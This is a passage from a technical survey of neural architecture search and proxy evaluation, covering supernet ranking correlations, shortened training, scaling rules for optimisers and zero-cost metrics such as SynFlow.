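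SGAS chooses the operation for one edge at a time and deletes the rejected ones, so the search ends with an ordinary network instead of a blend of operations. Its two versions had taus of 0.56 and 0.42, each from ten runs.

DARTS sometimes fails completely. In the NAS-Bench-201 results that Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann reproduce, the second-order version has an accuracy of 54.30% on CIFAR-10 with no variation between runs, the same as a cell made entirely of skip connections. Random search with a supernet averages 87.66% in the same search space.

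In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2020) found a wide range of search spaces in which DARTS produces degenerate architectures. The search reduced the blended network's validation loss, as intended, but the resulting architectures performed very badly on test data. The failures coincided with high curvature, meaning that the validation loss rose steeply when the $\alpha$ values moved away from the solution. Replacing the blend with one operation per edge moves the $\alpha$ values a long way from it.

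Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, attributed much of the collapse to using $\alpha$ to choose operations. They showed that an operation with a large $\alpha$ does not necessarily contribute much to the supernet. When they instead chose operations by how much the supernet's accuracy fell without each one, they extracted much better architectures from the same supernets. At least part of the collapse therefore came from selecting by $\alpha$, since the supernets themselves were usable.

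### Measurements of the ranking

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, tested whether supernet methods were better than no search. They ran DARTS, ENAS and NAO ten times each and trained every winner from scratch. For comparison, they also trained architectures drawn at random from the same space. On CIFAR-10, the three methods averaged between 96.6% and 96.9% accuracy, and random choice averaged about 96.5%. On a small language-modelling task, random choice beat two of the three. One reason random choice did so well is that the search spaces contained few bad architectures.

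A second experiment tested the search strategies separately from the supernet scores. Yu and colleagues ran ENAS and NAO on NAS-Bench-101 with supernet scores, then again with the true accuracies from the benchmark's table. The best architecture from ten ENAS runs had a 7% chance of beating the best of ten random ones when the search used the supernet, and a 90% chance when it used the true accuracies. For NAO, that chance rose from 62% to 92%. The strategies therefore worked, and the supernet's scores were leading them to worse architectures.

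They also directly compared the supernet's rankings with the rankings from training each network separately. Kendall's tau averaged 0.195 on the full NAS-Bench-101. It averaged -0.004 in a space of 32 small recurrent networks for language modelling, each of which they had trained ten times to establish its true quality.

Pourchot and colleagues suspected that studies with such low correlations had not recalibrated batch normalisation. The numbers for NAS-Bench-101 fit that explanation. Without recalibration, Pourchot and colleagues measured a Spearman correlation of 0.24. If scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a tau of about 0.16, close to the 0.195 that Yu and colleagues found. With recalibration, the Spearman correlation rose to 0.56, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.39 under the same assumption.

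Recalibration does not make a supernet's ranking reliable in every search space, however. *How Does Weight Sharing Help in Neural Architecture Search?* (Zhang, Zhang and Yang, 2020) trained supernets on five spaces and used recalibration on all the image ones. It also trained 550 architectures from scratch to get the true ranking in spaces where no benchmark table provided it. The Spearman correlation between the supernet's ranking and the true one was about 0.7 on NAS-Bench-201 and between 0.6 and 0.7 on NAS-Bench-101. On the DARTS space for CIFAR-10, it was 0.54 after 64 epochs of supernet training but fell to about 0.2 when training continued. On the DARTS space for language modelling, it dropped below zero, so choosing architectures by their supernet score could be worse than choosing at random.

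Researchers could not have detected the fall from 0.54 to 0.2 by looking only at the supernet. The average accuracy of candidates using the shared weights kept rising with longer training in all five spaces, with no sign of overfitting. Anyone who judged the supernet by that accuracy would have kept training it and ended up with a worse ranking. Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann likewise found that a supernet's average accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the architecture the search selected.

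A higher correlation does not guarantee a better search. Pourchot and colleagues divided NAS-Bench-101 into smaller spaces and compared supernet search with random search given the same computing time, including supernet training.

| Search space | Spearman correlation | Supernet's first choice, compared with random search (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with one node feeding the output | 0.68 | 1.37 better |
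| All of NAS-Bench-101 | 0.56 | 0.88 better |
| Cells with four nodes feeding the output | 0.64 | 0.68 worse |

The difference comes from which cells the supernet overrated. In the first space, it overrated cells with a residual connection, a direct link from the cell's input to its output. Such cells are better on average, so the bias helped the search. In the last space, it overrated cells with a 3×3 convolution at the first node. This large group of cells had excellent supernet scores but poor average accuracy, and it crowded out better cells that random search would sometimes find.

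Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across their search spaces. Supernets gave high scores to 3×3 convolutions on both NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201. Networks with these convolutions are relatively good in NAS-Bench-101. In NAS-Bench-201, however, the supernet gave high scores to a 3×3 convolution on the edge from the cell's input to its output, where almost all of the best architectures have a skip connection. On the language-modelling space, supernets gave high scores to the tanh activation function, which turned out to be a worse option. They also gave higher scores to large models, and in some cases the scores followed model size more closely than accuracy.

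These supernets underestimated the value of skip connections in the search space where DARTS selected only skip connections. Both methods share weights but have opposite biases, so it would be hard to predict a new supernet's bias without measuring it.

### Supernets that agree and are wrong

A natural way to check a supernet is to train another and see whether it gives the same ranking. Zhang and colleagues did this many times, and the table shows their results on NAS-Bench-101 after 1,000 epochs of training.

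| Supernet | Correlation with the baseline supernet | Correlation with true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0.618 |
| New random seed | 0.982 | 0.630 |
| Different learning rate and weight decay | 0.982 | 0.608 |
| Equal training for every operation | 0.967 | 0.683 |
| Multi-path sampling | 0.963 | 0.626 |

The supernets' rankings correlate far more closely with one another than with true performance. On NAS-Bench-201, even a supernet trained on a different image dataset had a correlation of 0.915 with the baseline. On the language-modelling space, supernets trained for different numbers of epochs produced closely matching rankings, but these were negatively correlated with true performance.

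With the earlier model $P = T + B + N$, we can estimate how much of the error is bias. Two supernets that differ only in their random seed share the target $T$ and the bias $B$, but each has its own noise $N$. If the bias is unrelated to the target, the two correlations are

$$\text{corr}(P_1, P_2) = \frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_B^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_N^2}, \qquad \text{corr}(P, T)^2 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_N^2}$$

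If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary correlations, the first is 0.982 and the second is 0.618<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.38. The target then accounts for 38% of the variance in scores, bias for 60% and noise for 2%. Averaging an unlimited number of such supernets would raise the correlation with true accuracy only from 0.618 to 0.624. If the two supernets' errors had been independent, the correlation between their scores would have been only 0.38.

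Agreement between supernets therefore shows only that the random seed has little effect, not that the supernets are accurate. Similarly, a model trained to imitate a supernet can agree with it without being accurate. Dhanush M and Joseph used a predictor that eventually ordered about 91% of pairs the same way as their supernet, but that figure doesn't measure how many pairs the supernet ordered correctly.

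Other experiments found much less agreement. Yu and colleagues trained ten supernets for recurrent networks with different seeds, and the tau between each supernet's ranking and the true ranking ranged from -0.116 to 0.282. Chen and colleagues scored 10,000 architectures, trained the same supernet for another 12 batches and scored them again. The tau between the two sets of scores was only 0.547. Chen and colleagues suggest that a candidate scores well if its layers happen to have been updated recently.

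The results probably conflict because the candidates varied more in quality in one study than in the other. Zhang and colleagues' table comes from a space where models range from 1 million to 13 million parameters, so a consistent bias has large differences to act on. Chen and colleagues' candidates were more alike. In another of their tests, eight networks that needed almost the same amount of computation had true accuracies between 84.6% and 85.8%. The supernet ordered 17 of the 28 pairs correctly after 150 epochs and 12 after 160. Both times, it gave the highest score to the same network, which was actually the fourth best.

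Chen and colleagues reduced the noise in supernet scores by fitting a model to thousands of them and ranking candidates by its predictions. This works if the errors are unrelated to the architecture, as they assume. A bias towards 3×3 convolutions breaks that assumption, and the fitted model would learn the bias too.

### Shortlists, better training and fidelity checks

Supernets can still save a great deal of computing if researchers accept a good architecture instead of the best one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers can use a supernet to find architectures in the top 10% but will have difficulty finding the best one. They tested this by keeping only the best architectures in each NAS-Bench space and measuring how much a supernet improved on random choice among them. On NAS-Bench-101 the advantage shrank as the remaining architectures became more alike. On NAS-Bench-201 it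 had almost disappeared when only the top eighth remained.

Some of that decline occurs simply because the candidates being compared are similar. But when Zhang and colleagues restricted NAS-Bench-201 to its best 1 in 128 architectures, the correlation rose back to 0.6, which purely random error would not produce. They suspect that the restriction removed the bias by removing the overrated convolutions.

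The practical response is to retrain several of the supernet's top-ranked architectures instead of only the first. In the search space where Pourchot and colleagues' supernet had done worse than random search by 0.68 points, retraining its top ten reduced the gap to a statistically insignificant 0.07. Still, regularised evolution, an older method that trains every candidate it tries, was more reliable than the supernet across the search spaces they tested.

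Training the supernet better also improves search results. Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann used more than 700 GPU-days to test 14 common choices in supernet design. With a well-trained supernet, random search reached 93.12% accuracy on NAS-Bench-101, up from 89.89%, and 92.71% on NAS-Bench-201, up from 87.66%. Most of the gain came from ordinary settings such as a lower learning rate, while several popular tricks made the results worse. However, they found the good settings by using benchmarks with known accuracies. In a new search space, researchers would have to train a sample of architectures from scratch to get those accuracies.

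Some recent studies train such a sample to check the ranking before relying on it. *Breaking Robustness Barriers in Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026), which searches for models that estimate what students have learned, reports rank correlations close to 1 on one accuracy measure for 50 random architectures. This is encouraging, but random architectures can differ widely, which can make them easier to rank. Chen and colleagues raised the same objection to an earlier supernet, whose ranking had looked excellent on 13 networks of very different sizes.

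Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked more thoroughly in *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records*. Their system uses language-model agents to propose designs for networks that predict outcomes such as death or readmission from hospital records. Each candidate inherits weights from a supernet and gets some further training before it is scored. For each of six prediction tasks, the team used records from a Boston hospital to compare this score with the result of training from scratch for 150 architectures. The Spearman correlation was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the three tasks with many possible labels, about 0.81 for length of stay, and between 0.41 and 0.57 for mortality and readmission.

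The check took far more computing than a search. Training one candidate from scratch took about 30 GPU-minutes, so training 150 would take 75 GPU-hours for a single task. A search over 30 candidates with the supernet took about one GPU-hour. The space had at most 256 architectures, so the team had trained more than half of it. Checking so much of a space is possible only when the space is this small, and worthwhile only if many later searches use the same supernet.

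The study also tested directly whether the supernet was worth using. In the same computing time, random search could score about 30 candidates with the supernet or train only two or three from scratch. It did better with the supernet in 10 of 12 comparisons across two hospital datasets. The two exceptions were mortality and readmission, the tasks with the weakest rankings. But both exceptions occurred in the second dataset, where the team had not measured the correlation, and the supernet helped on both tasks in the Boston data.

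## Shorter training and smaller models

The main alternative to a supernet is to train every candidate separately, in a shorter or smaller run than the full one. There are five common ways to shrink the training of an image network.

| Reduction | Compute left after halving it | How it can change the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Training epochs | 1/2 | Networks that learn quickly overtake networks that end up better |
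| Training images | 1/2 | Large networks memorise a small dataset sooner, so they look worse than they are |
| Image width and height | 1/4 | Fine detail disappears, and a 7×7 filter covers almost all of an 8×8 image |
| Channels (feature maps per layer) | about 1/4 | Networks that overfit at full width may not do so when narrow |
| Layers or cells | about 1/2 | Skip connections matter less, because shallow networks train well without them |

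### Learning curves that cross

*EcoNAS* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two networks whose ranking on CIFAR-10 reverses with longer training. After 30 epochs, network A had an accuracy of 82.42% and network B had 86.21%. After 600 epochs, A had 95.27% and B had 94.58%. A search that stopped at 30 epochs would select B by a margin of almost four percentage points, even though B is 0.7 points worse after 600 epochs.

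To see roughly where the curves cross, assume that each network's error falls as a power of the number of epochs $t$. The measured values then give

$$e_A(t) = 17.58\left(\tfrac{t}{30}\right)^{-0.438}, \qquad e_B(t) = 13.79\left(\tfrac{t}{30}\right)^{-0.312}$$

| Epochs | Accuracy of A (%) | Accuracy of B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (measured) | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| 60 | 87.0 | 88.9 |
| 120 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
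| 240 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| 600 (measured) | 95.3 | 94.6 |

B starts with the lower error, but A's error falls faster, and the curves cross after about 205 epochs. Real curves are less smooth. Most training schedules reduce the learning rate (the size of each step) towards the end, and accuracy often jumps when they do, so the crossing could come very late.

### Successive halving

Successive halving is a standard way to limit the damage from early cut-offs. The algorithm starts $n$ candidates on a small budget of $r$ epochs, keeps the best $1/\eta$ of them, gives the survivors $\eta$ times the budget, and repeats until one is left. In round $k$, counting from zero, the number of candidates and the epochs each has reached are

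$$n_k = \frac{n}{\eta^k}, \qquad r_k = r\,\eta^k$$

The name comes from the version with $\eta = 2$. The schedule below uses $n = 64$, $r = 10$ and $\eta = 4$, and survivors continue from where they stopped.

| Round | Candidates | Epochs reached | New epochs per candidate | New epochs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 10 | 10 | 640 |
| 1 | 16 | 40 | 30 | 480 |
| 2 | 4 | 160 | 120 | 480 |
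| 3 | 1 | 640 | 480 | 480 |

The total is 2,080 epochs, about a twentieth of the 40,960 it would take to train all 64 candidates in full.

This scheme can still find the eventual winner when curves cross, as long as that candidate is in the top quarter at every cut. If every candidate's error after $t$ epochs is within $\gamma(t)$ of its final error, any two candidates whose final errors differ by more than $2\gamma(t)$ must already be in the right order. This guarantee doesn't help with A and B, because after 30 epochs their errors are still 12.9 and 8.4 points above their final values, which differ by only 0.7 points. In practice, successive halving relies on the weaker assumption that good candidates fall behind only briefly or only by a little, which is harder to check.

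On the curves above, A would be nine points behind B after 10 epochs and would survive only if it were among the best 16 of the 64. If both networks reached the last cut at 160 epochs, B would still lead, with an error of 8.2% to A's 8.4%, and the algorithm would discard A. Keeping two finalists instead of one would have saved A but would have required 480 more epochs of training.

Zhou and colleagues built a similar scheme into an evolutionary search. Each cycle creates 16 new networks and trains them for 20 epochs. The eight best networks with 20 epochs of training get 20 more, and the four best with 40 get another 20, for an average of 35 epochs per new network. A search that trained every network for 35 epochs found an architecture with a test error of 2.94%, while the staged search reached 2.62% with the same number of epochs.

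Elsken and colleagues describe another approach, in which systems extrapolate the curves to predict each candidate's final accuracy from its first few epochs, then stop training the ones that look poor. Such a system could in principle predict that A will overtake B, but it has to learn from fully trained examples, which the search was meant to avoid.

### Which reductions preserve the order

Most searches use a low-compute setting chosen by habit. Zhou and colleagues compared 200 low-compute settings on 50 random networks, which they had also trained in full (36 channels, 32×32 images and 600 epochs). They measured how closely each setting's ranking of the networks matched the ranking from full training.

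Training for more epochs improved the ranking, with the largest gain between 30 and 60. For a fixed number of training steps, using all the images for fewer epochs worked better than using half the images for twice as many. Lower resolution usually made the ranking worse, but using fewer channels, which also reduces compute, made it better. Zhou and colleagues suspect that overfitting disturbs the ranking, because the narrow networks showed a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

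| Setting | Epochs | Channels | Image size | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues' search | 20 | 36 | 32×32 | 0.65 |
| AmoebaNet, an evolutionary search | 25 | 24 | 32×32 | 0.70 |
| EcoNAS, shorter version | 35 | 8 | 8×8 | 0.74 |
| EcoNAS | 60 | 8 | 8×8 | 0.85 |

The EcoNAS networks need roughly 1/256 of the full networks' computation per epoch, a saving that outweighs the extra epochs. The two older settings also used shallower networks, which Zhou and colleagues found worsened the ranking. If scores are normally distributed, raising rho from 0.65 to 0.85 raises the winner's expected performance among 1,000 candidates from 2.2 to 2.8 standard deviations above average. The EcoNAS search took 8 GPU-days, compared with 3,150 for AmoebaNet, and the team retrained only the top five networks it found.

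The optimizer's curse also applies to the choice of setting. EcoNAS's 0.85 stood out among 200 settings tested on only 50 networks, so that figure is probably a little too high, though the team got consistent results when they repeated some settings with 100 networks.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested the effect of training time on a harder set of candidates, 214 random architectures from the DARTS space, each trained for 600 epochs on CIFAR-10. The correlation between accuracy at a given epoch and final accuracy rose slowly and almost linearly, so there was no early point after which more training stopped improving the prediction. The final accuracies had a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of only 0.23 points, and such small differences take a long time to emerge. Averaging each network's accuracy over several neighbouring epochs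 strengthened the correlation, so part of the early error was noise.

### Adding up the training losses

Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*, reduce that noise with data that every training run already produces. Their score is the sum of the training losses so far:

$$\text{TSE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell\big(f_{\theta_{t,i}}(X_i), y_i\big)\right]$$

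TSE stands for training speed estimator. $T$ is the number of epochs so far, $B$ is the number of batches in an epoch, and $\ell$ is the loss on batch $i$, given the network's current weights $\theta_{t,i}$. The sum is the area under the training curve, so a network that learns quickly gets a lower, better score. Since the earliest epochs are erratic, Ru and colleagues recommend either counting only the latest epoch or giving later losses more weight.

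Judging a network by its training loss can reward memorisation, but in the first epoch the loss is effectively a test on new data, because the network meets each batch before learning from it. For linear models and infinitely wide networks with Bayesian updates, earlier work had proved that a sum of such losses bounds the marginal likelihood, a standard criterion for choosing between models. Ordinary networks satisfy neither condition, so the support for using the method on them is empirical. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) suggests that summing the losses adds a small bias but greatly reduces variance. On a sample of NAS-Bench-201 networks, the ranking by summed losses stayed consistent from epoch to epoch, while the ranking by validation accuracy fluctuated.

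In several search spaces, with at most half of the full training time, the summed loss ranked networks better than validation accuracy at the same epoch did. It also did better on sub-networks taken from a supernet, which Ru and colleagues trained for another 100 batches each. On NAS-Bench-201, the summed loss had a rank correlation of 0.70 with true accuracy, compared with 0.44 for validation accuracy. On the DARTS space, both correlations were weak, at 0.30 and 0.11.

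The method fails once networks start to overfit, because their training losses approach zero and no longer differ much. Ru and colleagues suggest training about ten networks to completion, finding the earliest epoch at which any of them overfits, and stopping at 90% of that number of epochs. Near the end of training, validation accuracy is the better score.

The estimator was also tested only on candidates that share the same training settings. Changing the learning rate or the regularisation directly alters the training loss, whether or not the final network is better. A research agent that can edit those settings therefore can't rely on the estimator unless someone first shows that it works across them. The estimator also doesn't solve the problem of slow learners, because it assumes that networks that learn faster end up more accurate.

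### Depth and larger datasets

DARTS searches with networks of 8 cells but builds the final network from 20, a mismatch researchers call the depth gap. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures at both depths and concluded that the gap is real. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.54, and some architectures moved by as many as 18 places.

Their control experiment makes this doubtful. They trained another 32 architectures twice at the same depth, changing only the random seed, and tau between the two runs was 0.48. Changing the depth reordered the architectures no more than repeating the run did. The candidates were so similar in quality that a single run could not rank them reliably at either depth, and this noise would hide any true effect of depth.

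*NASTransfer* (2020) tested a much larger change of scale by running four search methods on small image collections and training the resulting architectures on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. The table shows, in per cent, how far their accuracy was above or below that of random architectures from the same search space.

| Search method | Searched on Flowers102 (6,500 images) | Searched on CIFAR-10 (50,000) | Searched on CIFAR-100 (50,000) |
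|---|---|---|---|
| NSGANet | -9.2 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| ENAS | 6.1 | -16.3 | -11.8 |
| DARTS | 6.6 | 5.9 | -18.7 |
| NAO | 2.6 | 1.0 | -2.7 |

Larger proxy datasets did not reliably lead to better architectures. For three of the four methods, searching on 6,500 photographs of flowers produced better ImageNet architectures than searching on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100. Choosing a proxy similar to the target didn't reliably help either. For ImageNet-22K, which has 14 million images, searching on CIFAR-10 worked better than searching on small samples of ImageNet-22K itself.

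Individual entries in this table are unreliable, however. The ENAS architecture from CIFAR-10 had an ImageNet accuracy of 56.58% with one training seed and 72.69% with another, which would have moved it from last place to first. The effect of depth is harder to attribute to chance. When the number of cells rose from 20 to 60, the accuracy of the DARTS architecture from CIFAR-10 fell from 71.58% to 53.98%, taking it from best of the four to worst. Changing its seed at 20 cells had changed its accuracy by less than half a point.

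The spread in accuracy among 30 random architectures grew with the scale and difficulty of the dataset, which helps explain why small datasets are poor proxies. The architectures differ substantially on ImageNet but so little on CIFAR-10 that a search there gives little basis for ranking them.

### Architectures and datasets for language models

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. A laboratory might test an idea on a model with 100 million parameters (adjustable weights) before using it in one with hundreds of billions. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, including the standard transformer and several rivals, and found that the best one could change with scale.

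Some of the field's largest advances would have looked modest in small tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that replacing older recurrent networks with transformers and better balancing model size and data both brought much larger gains at high compute. It concludes that limits on compute would make such improvements harder to discover as well as harder to use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for automated research. The usual forecasting model multiplies algorithmic quality by training compute, which implies that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. If progress favours large scales, a sudden improvement in algorithms has its full effect only once there is enough compute to exploit it. A proxy based on small training runs would also underrate those algorithms.

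The most thorough measurement of how well small runs predict large ones concerns training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models and about 820,000 GPU-hours. They then measured how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two collections would give the billion-parameter model higher average accuracy on ten question-answering tests.

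Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better collection in about 80% of pairs, using roughly 2% of the compute. That corresponds to a tau of about 0.6 and leaves about 60 of the 300 pairs in the wrong order. Part of the error is noise, since for some collections the standard deviation across repeated runs of the billion-parameter model was as high as two percentage points on most tests.

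A scaling law, which is a curve fitted to results at several model sizes, can predict that one dataset will overtake another at a larger size, while a ranking at one size cannot. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of scaling laws, and none made better decisions than ranking the small models for the same compute. Fitting the curves requires several runs per dataset and adds errors. The high score of the simple ranking suggests that true crossings were fairly rare among these datasets, though the team found them hard to tell apart from noise.

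The results depended heavily on the choice of metric. Small models get hard questions wrong whatever their training data, so their accuracy can't show which dataset is better. The probability that a model assigns to the correct answer can still improve while its accuracy stays the same. On two programming tests, scoring the small models by this probability raised the share of correct decisions from near chance to about 80%, even though the large model was still judged by accuracy. It did not help on two mathematics tests. A metric works well when it differs more between datasets than between runs on the same dataset.

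*DataDecide* trained models on every dataset with the same settings at each size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that laboratories in practice tune the settings after choosing their data, so the best dataset is the one that performs best once the settings are tuned for it. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web-text collection and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original collection gave better results at one learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one.

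They explain the reversal by looking at a single training step. If $\eta$ is now the learning rate, the step changes the validation loss by about

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \ell^{\top} H\,\nabla \ell$$

The first term measures how closely the direction that improves the training loss matches the one that improves the validation loss. The second term depends on $H$, the curvature of the validation loss, and grows with the square of $\eta$. It can therefore reverse the ranking of two datasets at ordinary learning rates, but becomes negligible at very low ones.

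Wang and colleagues therefore recommend ranking datasets with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets, comparing small models with larger ones of up to a billion parameters that they tuned separately for each dataset. The Spearman correlation between the small and large models' rankings was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at very low ones. The small models trained at low rates perform much worse because they have barely learned anything, but they rank the datasets better. As with EcoNAS's narrow networks, a proxy run that looked less like the full run was more useful.

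### Optimisers and scaling rules

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. Most language models use one called AdamW, and many papers have announced replacements that train up to twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of these against a carefully tuned AdamW. They defined the speed-up as

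$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{D_{\text{AdamW}}}{D_{\text{new}}}$$

where each $D$ is the number of training tokens needed to reach the same loss.

No optimiser was twice as fast as AdamW. Many earlier claims used a weak baseline, and tuning only the learning rate in one popular AdamW recipe made it twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. The best new optimisers, such as Muon and Soap, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, with 130 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, average accuracy on ten downstream tests was no higher than with AdamW. A curve fitted to the results predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

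The length of training also changed the ranking. Muon was the best choice when models trained on 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and another optimiser, Kron, overtook it at 160. Within a single run, the loss curves of different optimisers could cross several times as the learning rate fell, so Wen and colleagues advise comparing only finished runs. *DataDecide*, however, found unfinished runs as good as finished ones for the same compute, probably because its candidates differed only in their data and shared one learning-rate schedule. A new optimiser changes how the network responds to the schedule, so a research agent that edits the optimiser in a five-minute run is at greater risk of misranking its candidates than one that changes only the data.

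Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage shrinks. They argue that large models often have poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that someone must fix before training. Nobody can afford to tune these by trial and error on a very large model, so the usual practice is to carry them over from a small one. A small mistake then has a large effect on the apparent speed-up. If loss falls with compute as $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, then

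$$\frac{dC}{C} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{dL}{L}$$

For language models, $\alpha$ can be as low as 0.05, so a loss that is 2% too high looks like a 40% reduction in compute.

The remedy is a rule for how each setting should change with size. The best known is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, which requires each training step to change a layer's output by the same amount whatever the layer's width. Take a layer with $d$ inputs. Each of its outputs is a sum of $d$ products, and Adam, the method on which AdamW builds, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. These changes line up with the inputs instead of cancelling, so the output moves by about $\eta d$. Keeping that constant requires

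$$\eta \propto \frac{1}{d}$$

The best learning rate at a width of 4,096 should therefore be 1/32 of the best rate at 128. Muon already normalises its updates, so its best learning rate for the square layers inside a network should not change with width.

Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimiser on a model with 190 million parameters, then scaled the learning rate by μP and made weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) proportional to 1/width. Muon, Soap and Shampoo kept a speed-up of about 1.4 up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared. Applying AdamW's scaling rule to Muon also reduced its speed-up to below 1.1 at the largest size.

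This shows that bad scaling can make a good idea look as if it fails at scale, but it doesn't fully explain Wen and colleagues' results. They saw the speed-up fall from 1.4 to about 1.3 between 130 and 520 million parameters, where they had tuned every optimiser directly. For 1.2 billion parameters they predicted the best settings from the smaller models with a fitted formula,

$$h(N, D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta$$

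where $h$ is the setting, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. They checked the formula for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion, so an error in Muon's predicted settings could account for some of the later drop. The two teams also used different batch sizes, and neither went beyond 1.4 billion parameters. Developers have since trained models with a trillion parameters using Muon, which proves that it works at that size but not how much faster it is than a well-tuned AdamW.

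Wen and colleagues' check on AdamW is also one of the clearest cases of small runs predicting a large one. The settings from the formula gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by the full search. Such predictions succeed because they model how the best setting changes as the network grows, instead of assuming that it stays the same.

Even these rules have a limited range. μP describes networks in the limit of infinite width, and Qiu and colleagues found that it was inaccurate for the Soap optimiser at realistic widths until they restricted Soap to blocks of fixed size. They also cite a larger study of Adam in which μP gave a learning rate that was considerably too high. When width changes by more than a factor of ten, they suggest measuring the remaining drift at several sizes and fitting a correction.

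## Zero-cost metrics

Training a million candidate networks takes too long even if each run is short, so zero-cost metrics score networks while their weights are still random. This can work only if some of the difference between good and bad architectures is visible before training. For example, a network that responds to every image in nearly the same way will probably be hard to train, whatever data it gets.

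### Activation overlap

Mellor, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Architecture Search without Training*, proposed the first metric of this kind. It applies to networks built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and output zero for negative ones. An image switches each unit either on (1) or off (0), so it produces a binary code with one digit per unit. If the network has $N_A$ units and images $i$ and $j$ have codes $c_i$ and $c_j$, the score is

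$$s = \ln |K|, \qquad K_{ij} = N_A - d_H(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $d_H$ is the Hamming distance, the number of digits in which the two codes differ. Each entry of the matrix $K$ counts the units that are in the same state, on or off, for two images, and $|K|$ is the determinant of $K$ for a whole batch. The table shows this calculation for two images and a network with four units.

| Codes | Matching units | Determinant | Score |
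|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 and 1010 | 4 | 4² - 4² = 0 | minus infinity |
| 1010 and 1001 | 2 | 4² - 2² = 12 | 2.48 |
| 1010 and 0101 | 0 | 4² - 0² = 16 | 2.77 |

Once the pattern of active units is fixed, the network is a linear function of its input. Two images with the same pattern go through the same linear function, which makes them hard to separate. Mellor and colleagues reasoned that a network whose patterns differ more between images should learn more easily.

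The score had a Kendall's tau of 0.57 with CIFAR-10 accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 and 0.29 on NAS-Bench-101, so it ordered about 79% and 64% of network pairs correctly. A search using only this score took 30 seconds to find a NAS-Bench-201 network with 92.81% accuracy. Replacing the images with random noise barely changed the general pattern of scores. Mellor and colleagues took this as a sign that the score measures the architecture and not the data, but it also means the score contains little information about which dataset the network will have to learn.

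The score also increases with network size. If a network has twice as many units and the same proportion of them match, every entry of $K$ doubles. This adds $n \ln 2$ to the score for $n$ images, or about 89 for the batches of 128 images that Mellor and colleagues used. Scores on NAS-Bench-201 ranged from roughly 1,300 to 1,700, so doubling the number of units can raise a network's rank substantially.

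### SynFlow

SynFlow comes from work on pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, wanted to choose the weights to delete before training. Their method makes every weight positive, feeds in a vector of ones instead of data, and adds up the outputs. For a simple network with $L$ layers of weights $W^{[1]}, \dots, W^{[L]}$, this total is

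$$R = \mathbf{1}^{\top} \left|W^{[L]}\right| \cdots \left|W^{[1]}\right| \mathbf{1}$$

Each weight's score is its value times the gradient of $R$ with respect to it. Adding these scores up gives a single number for the network:

$$S = \sum_{w} w\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial w}$$

SynFlow can be worked out by hand for a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Suppose the weights into the first hidden unit are 0.5 and -1, those into the second are 2 and 0.5, and the weights from the hidden units to the output are 1 and -0.5. Multiplying the absolute weights along each of the four paths from input to output gives 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.25, which add up to $R = 2.75$. A weight's score is the sum of the products for the paths that pass through it. Every path crosses each layer once, so the scores in each layer add up to 2.75, and the two layers together give a SynFlow score of 5.5. In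 general, a network with $L$ layers of weights has a SynFlow score of $S = L \times R$.

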